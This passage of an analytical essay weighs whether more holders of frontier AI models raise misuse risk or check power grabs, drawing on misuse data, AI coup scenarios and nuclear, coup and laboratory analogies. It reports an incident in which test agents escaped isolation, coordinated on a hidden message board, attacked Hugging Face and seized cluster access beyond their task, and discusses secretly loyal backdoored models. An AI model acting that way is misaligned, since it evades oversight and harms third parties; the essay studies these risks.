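There are many records of less severe misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33% of the actors as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The most dangerous actor used Claude to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries.

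These figures can't be used to calculate the rate of misuse per account. The 832 accounts are only the banned ones whose methods Anthropic knew enough about to classify, so the number of accounts misused is higher by an unknown amount. The figures also leave out the total number of accounts. If it were a million, the 832 would be 0.08% of them, and if it were ten million, 0.008%. Guru and colleagues also scored how worrying each actor's use was, not whether an attack succeeded, and probably few of the 832 could have caused a catastrophe.

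Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases include an espionage operation consistent with Russian state activity, which targeted more than 20 organisations, and a system for Mali's intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. All but one of the cases involved Anthropic's less capable models. The exception was illicit distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

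That is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about vetted holders. About 50 partners had Mythos Preview from April and about 200 from June, for a total of at most about 60 partner-years of access by the end of August. If p were 1% a year, the chance of seeing no misuse in that time would be 55%. Even if p were 3%, it would be 16%. A clean record of this length is evidence against a p of 5% or more, but it cannot distinguish 1% from 0.01%. The record is also reliable only if Anthropic noticed every case of misuse, and the Discord group shows that not everyone with access was a vetted partner.

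Another approach measures how much a model helps someone who is already trying. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received protocols, and their only training covered safety and the use of AI.

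Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. With so few successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect, and there are signs of a modest one. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled analysis of the tasks, which Hong and colleagues added afterwards, estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

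So in mid-2025 an extra novice with access to these models probably did not add much to the risk of an engineered virus. But the result is now more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. It also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who don't need help with the manual skills that most of the volunteers failed to master. The risk of misuse also depends on how many people would try, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

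In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), letting them revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

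Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the total risk would not be enough to calculate p, the yearly chance that any one holder causes a disaster. That also requires knowing how many people could cause one, which is part of the dispute over access. A 10% risk over five years implies a p of about 0.2% if there are ten independent holders, and about 0.0002% if there are ten thousand.

### The developer's own use

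The most serious incident of 2026 involved no customer. It happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To find out what the models could do and what safeguards they would need, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR with help from a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating on a message board they had set up in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

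The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a shortcut to the flags but believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. The scorer made no such check, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, so the agents broke into another company for no gain in score. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. In the following week they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

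Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, and of the usual causes, carelessness comes closest. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet against the rules. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what this meant. They rebuilt the package store, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. The withdrawal policy that Clymer and colleagues describe would have stopped the tests in May, but it only works if whoever notices an attempt recognises it and can reach the person with the power to act.

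The incident is also a reason not to count agents as if they were independent. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Many had noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined to help the others. METR's counts are rough because the investigators had six days on site and relied on often-unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Still, it makes more sense to treat the episode as one misuse by one holder than as 700 misuses.

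If there are five leading developers, one such incident in a year would suggest a p of 20% for each. A single event can't support that figure, since it is compatible with anything from below 1% to about 70%, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. But a developer may well have a higher p than its customers, because it has the newest models and sometimes has to weaken their safeguards to test them. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The model mainly responsible was a research model that only OpenAI held and had never intended to release.

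## How do more independent holders make a power grab harder?

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but a power grab would begin when people with the authority to direct a frontier model decided to use it against everyone else. The argument that more holders would make this harder starts from an older obstacle, which is that nobody can seize power alone.

### Why seizing power has taken many people

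A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out decrees and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, and a plotter who expects refusals may never try. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies.

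One danger is an AI workforce that obeys only the person at the top. Some soldiers may refuse a general's order to surround a parliament, but drones built to obey a single commander would carry it out. Armies will presumably hesitate to automate this much, though Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to make them move faster. Strikes would also be much less effective once AI could do the strikers' jobs.

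The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have its AI researchers train the next model to serve him while appearing to serve its users. That model would help train its successor, and the loyalty could pass from each model to the next until an army or ministry bought one that had it. Researchers have already built models that behave normally until a particular cue appears in their input, then do something harmful.

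A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable model for themselves. This would give them the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, none of whom would resign or talk to a journalist.

Additional holders help most when a group's power depends on exclusive access to a frontier model, because that access stops being exclusive once someone outside the group has a comparable model. They help somewhat against secret loyalties in AI models, because outsiders with the right skills can look for those loyalties. They help much less against an army whose machines openly obey the president, because any one of several companies could supply the machines.

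### How another holder could stop a grab

Another holder might notice the plot early. A company that trains frontier models knows roughly how much computing power, staff and time an advance takes, so it is more likely than a newspaper to notice when a rival's spending no longer matches the models it sells. That mismatch may mean the rival is keeping a stronger model for itself. The company can also buy access to a rival's model and test whether its advice favours particular people, unless the rival uses the model only internally.

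Noticing a plot achieves little unless people believe the warning. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, argues that if only one project existed, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing. Suppose an employee leaks evidence that a company has trained its model to favour its chief executive. The company denies it, and few legislators can judge the evidence. Engineers at a rival could rerun the tests and explain the result. People might not take the rival's word alone, because it would gain from the scandal, but they would find it hard to dismiss a test that a third company could repeat.

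Holders can also use their AI to defend themselves and others. Cotra compares this with police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. A company trying to break into a ministry's computers would need flaws that the ministry hadn't repaired, and a rival's model might find them first. Auditors may need AI to catch fraud that happens too fast and too often for people to follow. This protection is less dependable against a new weapon, because there may be no defence even if the defender's model is equally good.

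A government with several suppliers can drop one it distrusts, and no single supplier can paralyse it by switching off a service. It can also use one company's model to inspect another's work. But switching takes time, so an army that has built its systems around one model for two years may have fewer real alternatives than it has contractors.

### What the check depends on

Let g be the chance of a successful power grab when there is one holder, and q the chance that any one other holder fails to stop it. If the others succeed or fail independently, a grab by one of n holders gets past all the others with probability g × q^(n−1). If g is 10% and q is 50%, one other holder lowers the chance to 5% and four lower it to 0.6%. One good holder is enough to prevent a power grab, whereas misuse can cause harm if even one holder is bad.

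The chance that a rival fails to stop a grab, q, is probably higher than 50%. To stop one, a rival has to notice it, have a model close enough in capability to matter, be willing to act and be able to act in time. Suppose the chances of these are 70%, 50%, 60% and 50%, each given that the earlier conditions are met. The rival then stops the grab only 10.5% of the time, so q is 89.5%, and four such rivals lower the chance of a successful grab from 10% to 6.4%. These figures are invented, but the chance of meeting four moderately likely conditions is usually small.

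Cotra worries that companies with nearly equal AI capability may not stay that way, because a small lead can grow. Two companies might be three months apart, both improving at today's pace, when the leader's AI becomes good enough to speed up its research tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. If the follower then speeds up tenfold too, it is still three months behind, but the difference between the two models is ten times what it was.

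The gap between the leader and its rivals will depend on how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research as well as people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* concludes that nobody can yet rule out a very fast, long-lasting acceleration concentrated in one project. Cotra describes two things the leader might then do. It could sell its AI to the police and the army while training it to obey the company's own chief executive, which would be like filling the government with foreign double agents. Or it could keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten even the American military. In either case, four rivals with much weaker models would be little better than one at stopping it.

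A runaway lead defeats every rival at once, so their failures are not independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leader gets too far ahead for any rival to stop, and that each rival's overall chance of failing is still 50%. With four rivals, a power grab succeeds about 30% of the time, compared with 6% if they failed independently. Adding more rivals can't bring the chance of success below 30%.

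Keeping several companies evenly matched would help, but it intensifies the race between them, and Cotra considers it hard to achieve. She proposes a rule about selling internal models, and also that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly retraining them. The training and controls would make a power grab harder even if there were only one company, as long as a third party could verify them.

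Competing companies aren't fully independent if they rely on the same chip supplier, investors or government, or if their models share faults. Cotra points out that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries would probably have similar training. If both were severely misaligned, pursuing goals their developers never intended, they might cooperate against both governments. Hostility between two holders therefore doesn't guarantee that their AI systems will check each other.

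Independent holders may be unwilling to act against a power grab, or have limited means to do so. A company that depends on government contracts may keep quiet about a president's plot, and one that hopes to catch up may prefer copying a rival's methods to exposing them. A willing company can publish evidence, refuse to cooperate and supply the victims with AI, but it can't arrest anyone. A customer that rents its model from the plotter can do even less once the plotter closes its account, although the customer may already have collected evidence.

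Competition can also weaken an older check on power, the ability of soldiers, officials and workers to refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions have served people's interests largely because they needed people. Once AI does the work better, leaders who keep humans in their jobs lose out to those who don't, so people can be replaced without anyone plotting it. Ten rival companies might watch one another closely and still, by competing, speed up the replacement of the people whose refusal would once have stopped a coup.

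### One western project or several

Some proposals would merge western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In Forethought's comparison, a merger means one project does all the pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its broad abilities.

Under a single project, Western companies would stop racing one another, though teams inside the project might still compete. The gain in safety could be modest, since regulation can also slow a race. Competition sometimes improves safety too, as when companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers who want a safer product and can recognise one. But *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay that deliberately gives only the case against a single project, grants that many developers may find it harder to agree on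 high safety standards.

Pooling the West's computing power in one project might lengthen the American lead over China and so leave time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But the merged project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by pooling its own resources or blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause when pausing mattered most.

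It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them and probably more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. Some weak points come from the number of staff and buildings, so a very large single project could have more of them than several small ones. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop ordinary thieves from stealing the weights than to stop China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

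The clearest drawback of a merger is that it concentrates power. A single project would have no competitor to expose it or lure away its customers, so it would have less reason to sell its best models. It would also become more entangled with the government, because the president and other officials can work closely with one project more easily than with five. Lawmakers could limit these effects by having private companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by restricting its lobbying. But a project that had become powerful enough could ignore those policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

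Forethought tentatively judges centralisation "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way. It says this judgment could be wrong if the government can't secure several projects at once or regulate the race between them, if China wouldn't speed up much in response to a merger, or if somebody could design a single project with checks that hold. Forethought expects that how well either arrangement is run will matter more than whether there is one project or several.

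Forethought disputes the view that the choice is moot because the projects will merge anyway. Rising training costs do favour fewer projects, but Forethought argues that two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, and that competition law works against monopolies. A government can also get involved through contracts without merging projects.

### The case against more projects

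When the note appeared on a forum as *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the most detailed objection concerned AI that escapes its developers' control. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains both aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and misaligned ones. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. In the commenter's example, if each draw carried a 5% risk of disaster, five independent projects would carry a combined risk of 22.6%.

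The objection assumes that one misaligned system outweighs the aligned ones. The commenter argued that destroying or extorting humanity is easier than protecting it, so building an aligned system three months before a misaligned one would not add much safety. The commenter also noted a resemblance to the unilateralist's curse, but here each project takes its own risk, as in the formula for misuse.

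The same commenter applied the argument to theft, again with invented numbers. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. If there are three projects and the thieves have to divide their effort, their chance of success against each might fall to 33%, but the chance of at least one theft would be about 70%.

One of the note's authors replied that a single good project might also save the rest. It could find a way to align AI and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to misalignment, or show that safe development can be profitable. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The commenter thought a shared solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk, but gave the other two outcomes 30% and 20%. The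 commenter also doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

Both may be right at different times. The author expected good projects to have more influence for the next few years, but conceded that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. In a later exchange, the two agreed that recent events had been discouraging, because companies had released models that blatantly lied and customers had used them anyway. By then the author was more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

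Much of the disagreement depends on how large each risk is relative to the others. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and acknowledge that they hadn't modelled the trade-off. Someone who puts it at 40% could accept everything they say about power and still want one project, since it matters little who runs the project if nobody can control the AI. The risk of weapons of mass destruction spreading could also favour a single project.

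### Plots that involve a government

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people ends up controlling the future. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving this century and reliably doing what the people in charge of it intend. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so they are best read as one person's considered opinion.

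Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. Most of the total comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two routes nonplus rates as most likely are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders come out lower mainly because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. Forethought likewise argues in *AGI and World Government* that a private company is the kind of developer least likely to become a de facto world government.

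Governments may not keep this advantage. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies are already gaining power relative to the public sector (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). This is far from showing that a company could defeat an army. But in Cotra's scenario, the army already runs on the company's AI, so soldiers and tanks offer much less protection.

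If nonplus is roughly right, extra companies can reduce the total risk only modestly. If they halved the risk from company leaders acting alone and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 23% to 19%.

If an autocracy is overtaking the democracies, another western company with a frontier model might come up with ideas that keep the West ahead, but the autocracy's spies could also steal the weights from it. A group of western companies also couldn't do much to restrain a foreign ruler who already had a comparable model and an army.

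Additional companies are a better safeguard when a democratic head of government needs a company's help to seize power. Those that refuse can warn the public and keep supplying courts, legislatures and opposition parties. However, the head of government needs only one willing partner among the leading companies. If each company has an independent 10% chance of agreeing, going from one company to five raises the chance of finding a partner from 10% to 41%. The most willing company determines whether the head of government finds one, much as the most optimistic agent determines whether a group acts in the unilateralist's curse. Whether the other four can then stop the plot depends on how good their models are and on whether the government lets them operate.

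The state might not let companies stay independent. A reader of Cotra's essay thought a company was much less likely to overpower the state than to be fully or partially nationalised, with the executive branch controlling releases and the details of what models are trained to value. Five companies that all take such orders from one president are effectively one holder. A legislature or court with its own secure access to a strong model would probably be a better safeguard against this kind of power grab than a sixth company.

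### Every new holder could also be a plotter

The formula g × q^(n−1) gives the chance that one particular holder seizes power. But each new holder might also try to seize power itself. If all n holders are equally likely to try and equally capable, the total chance is roughly n × g × q^(n−1) when g is small. In the table, g is 1%.

| Holders | Total chance if q = 20% | Total chance if q = 50% | Total chance if q = 80% |
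|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

A second holder lowers the total only if it would stop more than half of the other's attempts. When q is 80%, the total rises until there are four holders and does not fall below its level for one holder until there are 13. With the q of 89.5% calculated earlier, that takes 33 holders, many more than the number of companies now near the frontier. Having a handful of holders can therefore be more dangerous than having one when checks are weak, although strong checks quickly make it safer.

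The calculation probably overstates the danger from newcomers. A company that is never in the lead has less chance of seizing power than the leader, and a leader who expects rivals to intervene may not try. The calculation also leaves out holders who are useful as watchdogs but could hardly seize power themselves, such as a hospital network that uses a strong model to defend its computers. Adding such holders lowers q^(n−1) without adding many plotters.

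Holders may also collude. If two of five companies plot together, only three are left to stop them, and with a q of 50% this doubles the chance that nobody does, from 6.25% to 12.5%. The partners can also pool their computing power and staff, which may make them too strong for the others to stop. But a joint plot involves more people who might expose it, and each partner has to trust the other not to keep the power for itself.

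## What do nuclear weapons, rival armies and pathogen laboratories show?

Nobody has yet used a frontier model to try to seize a country, so any estimate of how often other holders would stop such an attempt is a guess. Older dangers offer some evidence. Political scientists have argued since the early 1980s about whether the world is safer with more nuclear-armed states, and they have also studied how coups turn out when a ruler keeps several armed forces instead of one. Biosecurity researchers have estimated how likely a dangerous virus is to escape from at least one of many laboratories.

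### Would more nuclear states mean fewer wars?

Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons change their owners' behaviour, which the common view of their spread overlooks. Most people reason about these weapons much as they do about misuse. They think each state that has them adds a chance of a launch in anger or by accident, so more states are worse. Waltz reasoned that leaders start wars when they expect to win with losses they can bear. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although they thought their forces evenly matched. Leaders can't have that hope against a nuclear-armed enemy, because it can destroy their cities even while it is losing. Waltz wrote that a country in a conventional war is uncertain about winning, while a country in a nuclear war is uncertain about "surviving or being annihilated".

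On this view, a state needs only enough weapons to survive a surprise attack and retaliate, which even a fairly poor country can afford. Waltz expected poor countries to be at least as careful as the superpowers, since weak states usually act more cautiously than strong ones.

But he wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that states had time to learn to live with them. He also thought two great powers were safer than several, because each knows who its enemy is and can judge that enemy's strength. He expected new arsenals to leave the United States and the Soviet Union far ahead of everyone else. His argument therefore supports a growing number of minor holders alongside two dominant ones, rather than ten equals.

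Scott Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book that presents both men's cases. He argues that the military organisations that look after nuclear weapons don't behave like a single rational state. They work by routine, look for the dangers they already know, and contain units that pursue their own interests.

Deterrence is stable only if no country attacks a rival that is still building its first bombs, both sides have forces that would survive a surprise attack, and nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without authority. Sagan thinks armed forces are unlikely to meet these conditions unless civilians control them firmly. For instance, officers are more inclined than civilians to strike a rival early, because their training favours the offensive and they regard managing the postwar world as the politicians' job.

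Sagan looks for these problems first in the United States, reasoning that if they occur under strong civilian control, they are probably worse elsewhere. He compares the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, which two states managed once. He also doubts that outsiders can help much, because he expects American advice on civilian control to work best in the countries that need it least. A voluntary safety standard for AI developers has the same weakness.

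The historical record can't settle the argument, because it fits both Waltz's theory and Sagan's view that the peace has been precarious. No state has fired a nuclear weapon at an enemy since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country to have one. But if the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, 77 years would still pass without one about 46% of the time.

### Models in which risk rises and then falls

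Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) modelled Waltz's intuition in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*. They assume that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, but that fear of retaliation makes this unlikely between two nuclear states. In their model, as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

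As nuclear weapons spread, the number of pairs of states in which only one side has the bomb rises and then falls. Among 20 states, there are 19 such pairs when one state has the bomb, 100 when ten do, and none when all 20 do. Sagan writes that Bueno de Mesquita and Riker favoured giving nuclear weapons selectively to states that had none and faced a nuclear-armed adversary.

Accidents change the answer, because fear of retaliation doesn't prevent them. Suppose that each unequal pair has a 0.01% chance of a nuclear war in a given year, that two nuclear states never fight one deliberately, and that each nuclear state has a 0.1% chance of causing a nuclear disaster by accident. Because these chances are so small, their sum is almost exactly the total risk.

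| Nuclear states out of 20 | Unequal pairs | Yearly risk of deliberate war | Yearly risk of accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.19% | 0.10% | 0.29% |
| 5 | 75 | 0.75% | 0.50% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 15 | 75 | 0.75% | 1.50% | 2.25% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

In the model, deliberate war disappears once every state is armed, but the total risk is then about seven times as high as with one nuclear state. If the accident rate were 0.2% instead, the total risk would rise with every additional nuclear state. The model also barely covers the transition from one nuclear state to 20, during which the world would have to pass through the most dangerous middle stretch and might stay there for decades.

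Intriligator and Brito (1981) had taken up the same question a year earlier in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*. They returned to it in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996), warning that even if each nuclear state becomes less likely to start a war as others arm, we need to know how much less likely to tell whether the total risk rises or falls.

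Suppose five nuclear states each have a 0.2% yearly chance of starting a nuclear war, for a total of about 1%. A sixth state with the same chance joins them, and its presence makes all six more careful. If each state's chance falls by a tenth, to 0.18%, the total still rises to about 1.08%. The total falls only if each state's chance drops by more than a sixth. The same reasoning applies to the claim that one more AI company would make the others behave better, but nobody has the numbers to do the calculation.

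In another model, which deals with the number of weapons rather than the number of states, the pair argued that some arms races can lead to peace and some disarmament to war. This drew a similar complaint in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, where *Arms Races and War Initiation* traced those results to questionable assumptions about when a state would attack or hold back.

### Evidence from real crises

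We can't estimate the chance of a nuclear war between nuclear states statistically, since there has never been one, but crises are common enough to study. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined how international crises ended between 1945 and 2000. States with nuclear weapons were more likely to get their way against opponents without them than against nuclear opponents. Crises between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state were also expected to be much shorter than those between non-nuclear states.

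The nuclear crisis data are some of the best available evidence on exclusive access. The only side with a capability gains leverage without using it, and loses much of that leverage when its opponent gets the same capability. A company or government that alone had a greatly superior model might similarly win disputes without attacking anybody. We can't tell from the crisis data how large this effect would be, because nuclear weapons threaten destruction, while a model's advantage may lie in speed, secrecy or money.

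A companion paper, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), found that opponents of nuclear states show restraint in using violence, which supports Waltz. But it found that the weapons had little effect on how often crises happened. They also don't rule out fighting between two nuclear states. India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War, one of the cases in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

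Beardsley and Asal found that states still developing nuclear weapons were more prone to crises, which fits Sagan's worry about early attacks. According to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, there have been more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the targeted programmes were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. Waltz had thought such attacks unlikely, because the victim could restart its programme unless the attacker destroyed everything or occupied the country.

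A newcomer to frontier AI may face and cause the most danger in the same period. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive model within a year has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres now, and less reason once the model exists and the rival can retaliate. So the risk depends on how quickly the number of holders changes as well as on the number itself.

Countries that have nuclear weapons also give others reason to acquire them. In Waltz's account, most countries that want the bomb either face a nuclear-armed or stronger enemy or doubt that an ally would fight for them. Britain and France kept their own nuclear forces largely because they doubted that the United States would sacrifice American cities to save European ones. Countries that rely on American AI models have similar reason to doubt the United States.

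### Rival armies and coups

Many power grabs begin inside one country, unlike the threats that nuclear states watch for in one another. Rulers have long tried to prevent such power grabs by "counterbalancing", which means keeping presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the regular army's command. Any force that tries to take over then risks resistance from the others.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested whether counterbalancing works, using new data on many countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies. Coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist. De Bruin found less support for the idea that separate forces have trouble coordinating a plot.

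However, rulers who counterbalance face no fewer coup attempts, according to *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état*, Hamilton College's account of the study. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, another page from the college, De Bruin describes her 2020 book and says counterbalancing can even provoke new attempts, because the regular army resents its rivals. She says it also makes any attempt more likely to grow into a civil war, because neither armed force can easily back down once each has chosen a side. Her book compares a 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic that succeeded without bloodshed with a 1965 attempt there that became a civil war.

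The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* puts the success rate of coup attempts at nearly half. Suppose that, without counterbalancing, 100 attempts would produce 50 successful coups. If counterbalancing with a second force cut the success rate to 30% but led to 50% more attempts, 150 attempts would produce 45 successes. Failed coups would rise from 50 to 105, and each could start a war. The population might therefore be in more danger even though the ruler would be slightly safer.

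Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) note in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* that scholars had generally thought dividing an army into rival organisations was effective against coups. But a study shortly before theirs found no evidence that it lowered the risk of coup attempts or of their success. De Bruin later also found no evidence that it reduced attempts, but did find that it made them less likely to succeed.

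The number of rival forces may well matter too, since each new force adds another commander who might plot. But De Bruin's estimate is an average effect of having any rival forces, so it can't show what number would be safest.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, covers a wider set of protective measures. It found that sophisticated precautions ended runs of coups and gave rulers more time, but that the underlying risk stayed high even for rulers who stayed in power. Dividing the forces may also weaken them against a foreign enemy. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that measures against coups harm performance in battle. People who want to merge western AI projects to stay ahead of China similarly fear dividing talent and computing power.

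De Bruin's most useful finding for AI is about why the rival forces resist. A rival AI company would likewise need a reason to step in, such as the expectation that it would lose its business or its freedom if the plot succeeded. A company that expected to do well under the new rulers would lack that reason, as would a palace guard that had already made a deal with the plotters.

The findings also weaken the hope that expected resistance will deter people from trying to seize power. Soldiers still attempt coups against rulers whose other forces may well stop them, perhaps because they overrate their chances or fear the consequences of waiting. Failed attempts can also do great harm, which calculations that count only successful ones leave out. If two companies had AI systems running parts of rival armed forces, a power grab that led to a long fight between them might be worse than one that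 quickly succeeded.

Timing matters when setting up a new force, as it does when a state builds a bomb. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that dictators who divide their security forces run a significant risk of military retaliation. A government would run a similar risk if it waited until one AI company was dominant before building up a competitor, so it would do better to act while the company still needed its permission.

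Counterbalancing differs from the case for many AI holders because rulers, many of them dictators, use it to protect themselves. It offers little evidence about how to stop a president who commands all the rival forces and wants to stay in power illegally. Coup data don't cover secret takeovers either, since the definition of a coup attempt that The Strategy Bridge quotes includes only "illegal and overt actions".

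### Pathogen laboratories

Researchers in some laboratories alter bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals, hoping to learn how a pandemic might start. A worker who catches such a virus without noticing could carry it home. In *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) asked how likely this is to happen in at least one of the laboratories doing the work.

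Klotz and Sylvester started with a government report on American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, it recorded four infections that staff at laboratories with the second-highest containment level had not detected or reported. An average of 292 laboratories were registered over those seven years, which gives 2,044 laboratory-years and a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Klotz and Sylvester consider this an underestimate, because the 292 included laboratories at other containment levels, which made the denominator too large.

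The rest of their calculation uses the same formula as the one for misuse. If ten laboratories work for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100, or 18%. Their worst case uses the rate of about 2.4% a year implied by an early risk assessment for a planned animal disease centre in Kansas, which raises the chance over ten years to 91%.

An escape doesn't always start a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester cite an earlier estimate that each infected worker has a 1% to 30% chance of starting one, depending on how contagious the virus is, how the worker travels and whether anyone quarantines the worker's contacts. Multiplying 91% by 30% gives their headline figure of 27%. With the 0.2% rate, the result would be about 0.2% to 5%, which is still alarming for a disaster that they think could kill more than 100 million people.

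The worst-case estimate is also less reliable than the lower one. The Kansas assessment concerned foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, and its rate may not apply to a flu virus in a different kind of building. The 0.2% figure comes from real infections, but four events are too few to give a precise rate. Statistical uncertainty alone would allow an annual rate between about 0.05% and 0.5%, which puts the ten-year risk between 5% and about 40%.

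### Whose estimate of the rate?

Much larger disagreements come from estimating the rate in different ways. Ron Fouchier, one of the virologists doing the research, calculated the risk from the precautions in his own laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, reports the result as one chance in ten million per worker per year, or one in a million for a laboratory with ten workers. That is 2,000 times lower than Klotz's own rate. Ten such laboratories would have a 0.01% chance of an escape in ten years. The same formula therefore gives anything from 0.01% to 91%, depending on the rate used.

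Nobody could check Fouchier's figure against experience, because at that rate ten laboratories would be expected to produce one escape in about 100,000 years. The officials who assessed the Kansas centre later cut their estimate of the risk over the building's 50-year life from about 70% to 0.11%. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, objected that the new figure was based on too little human error and mishandled how one failure can lead to another.

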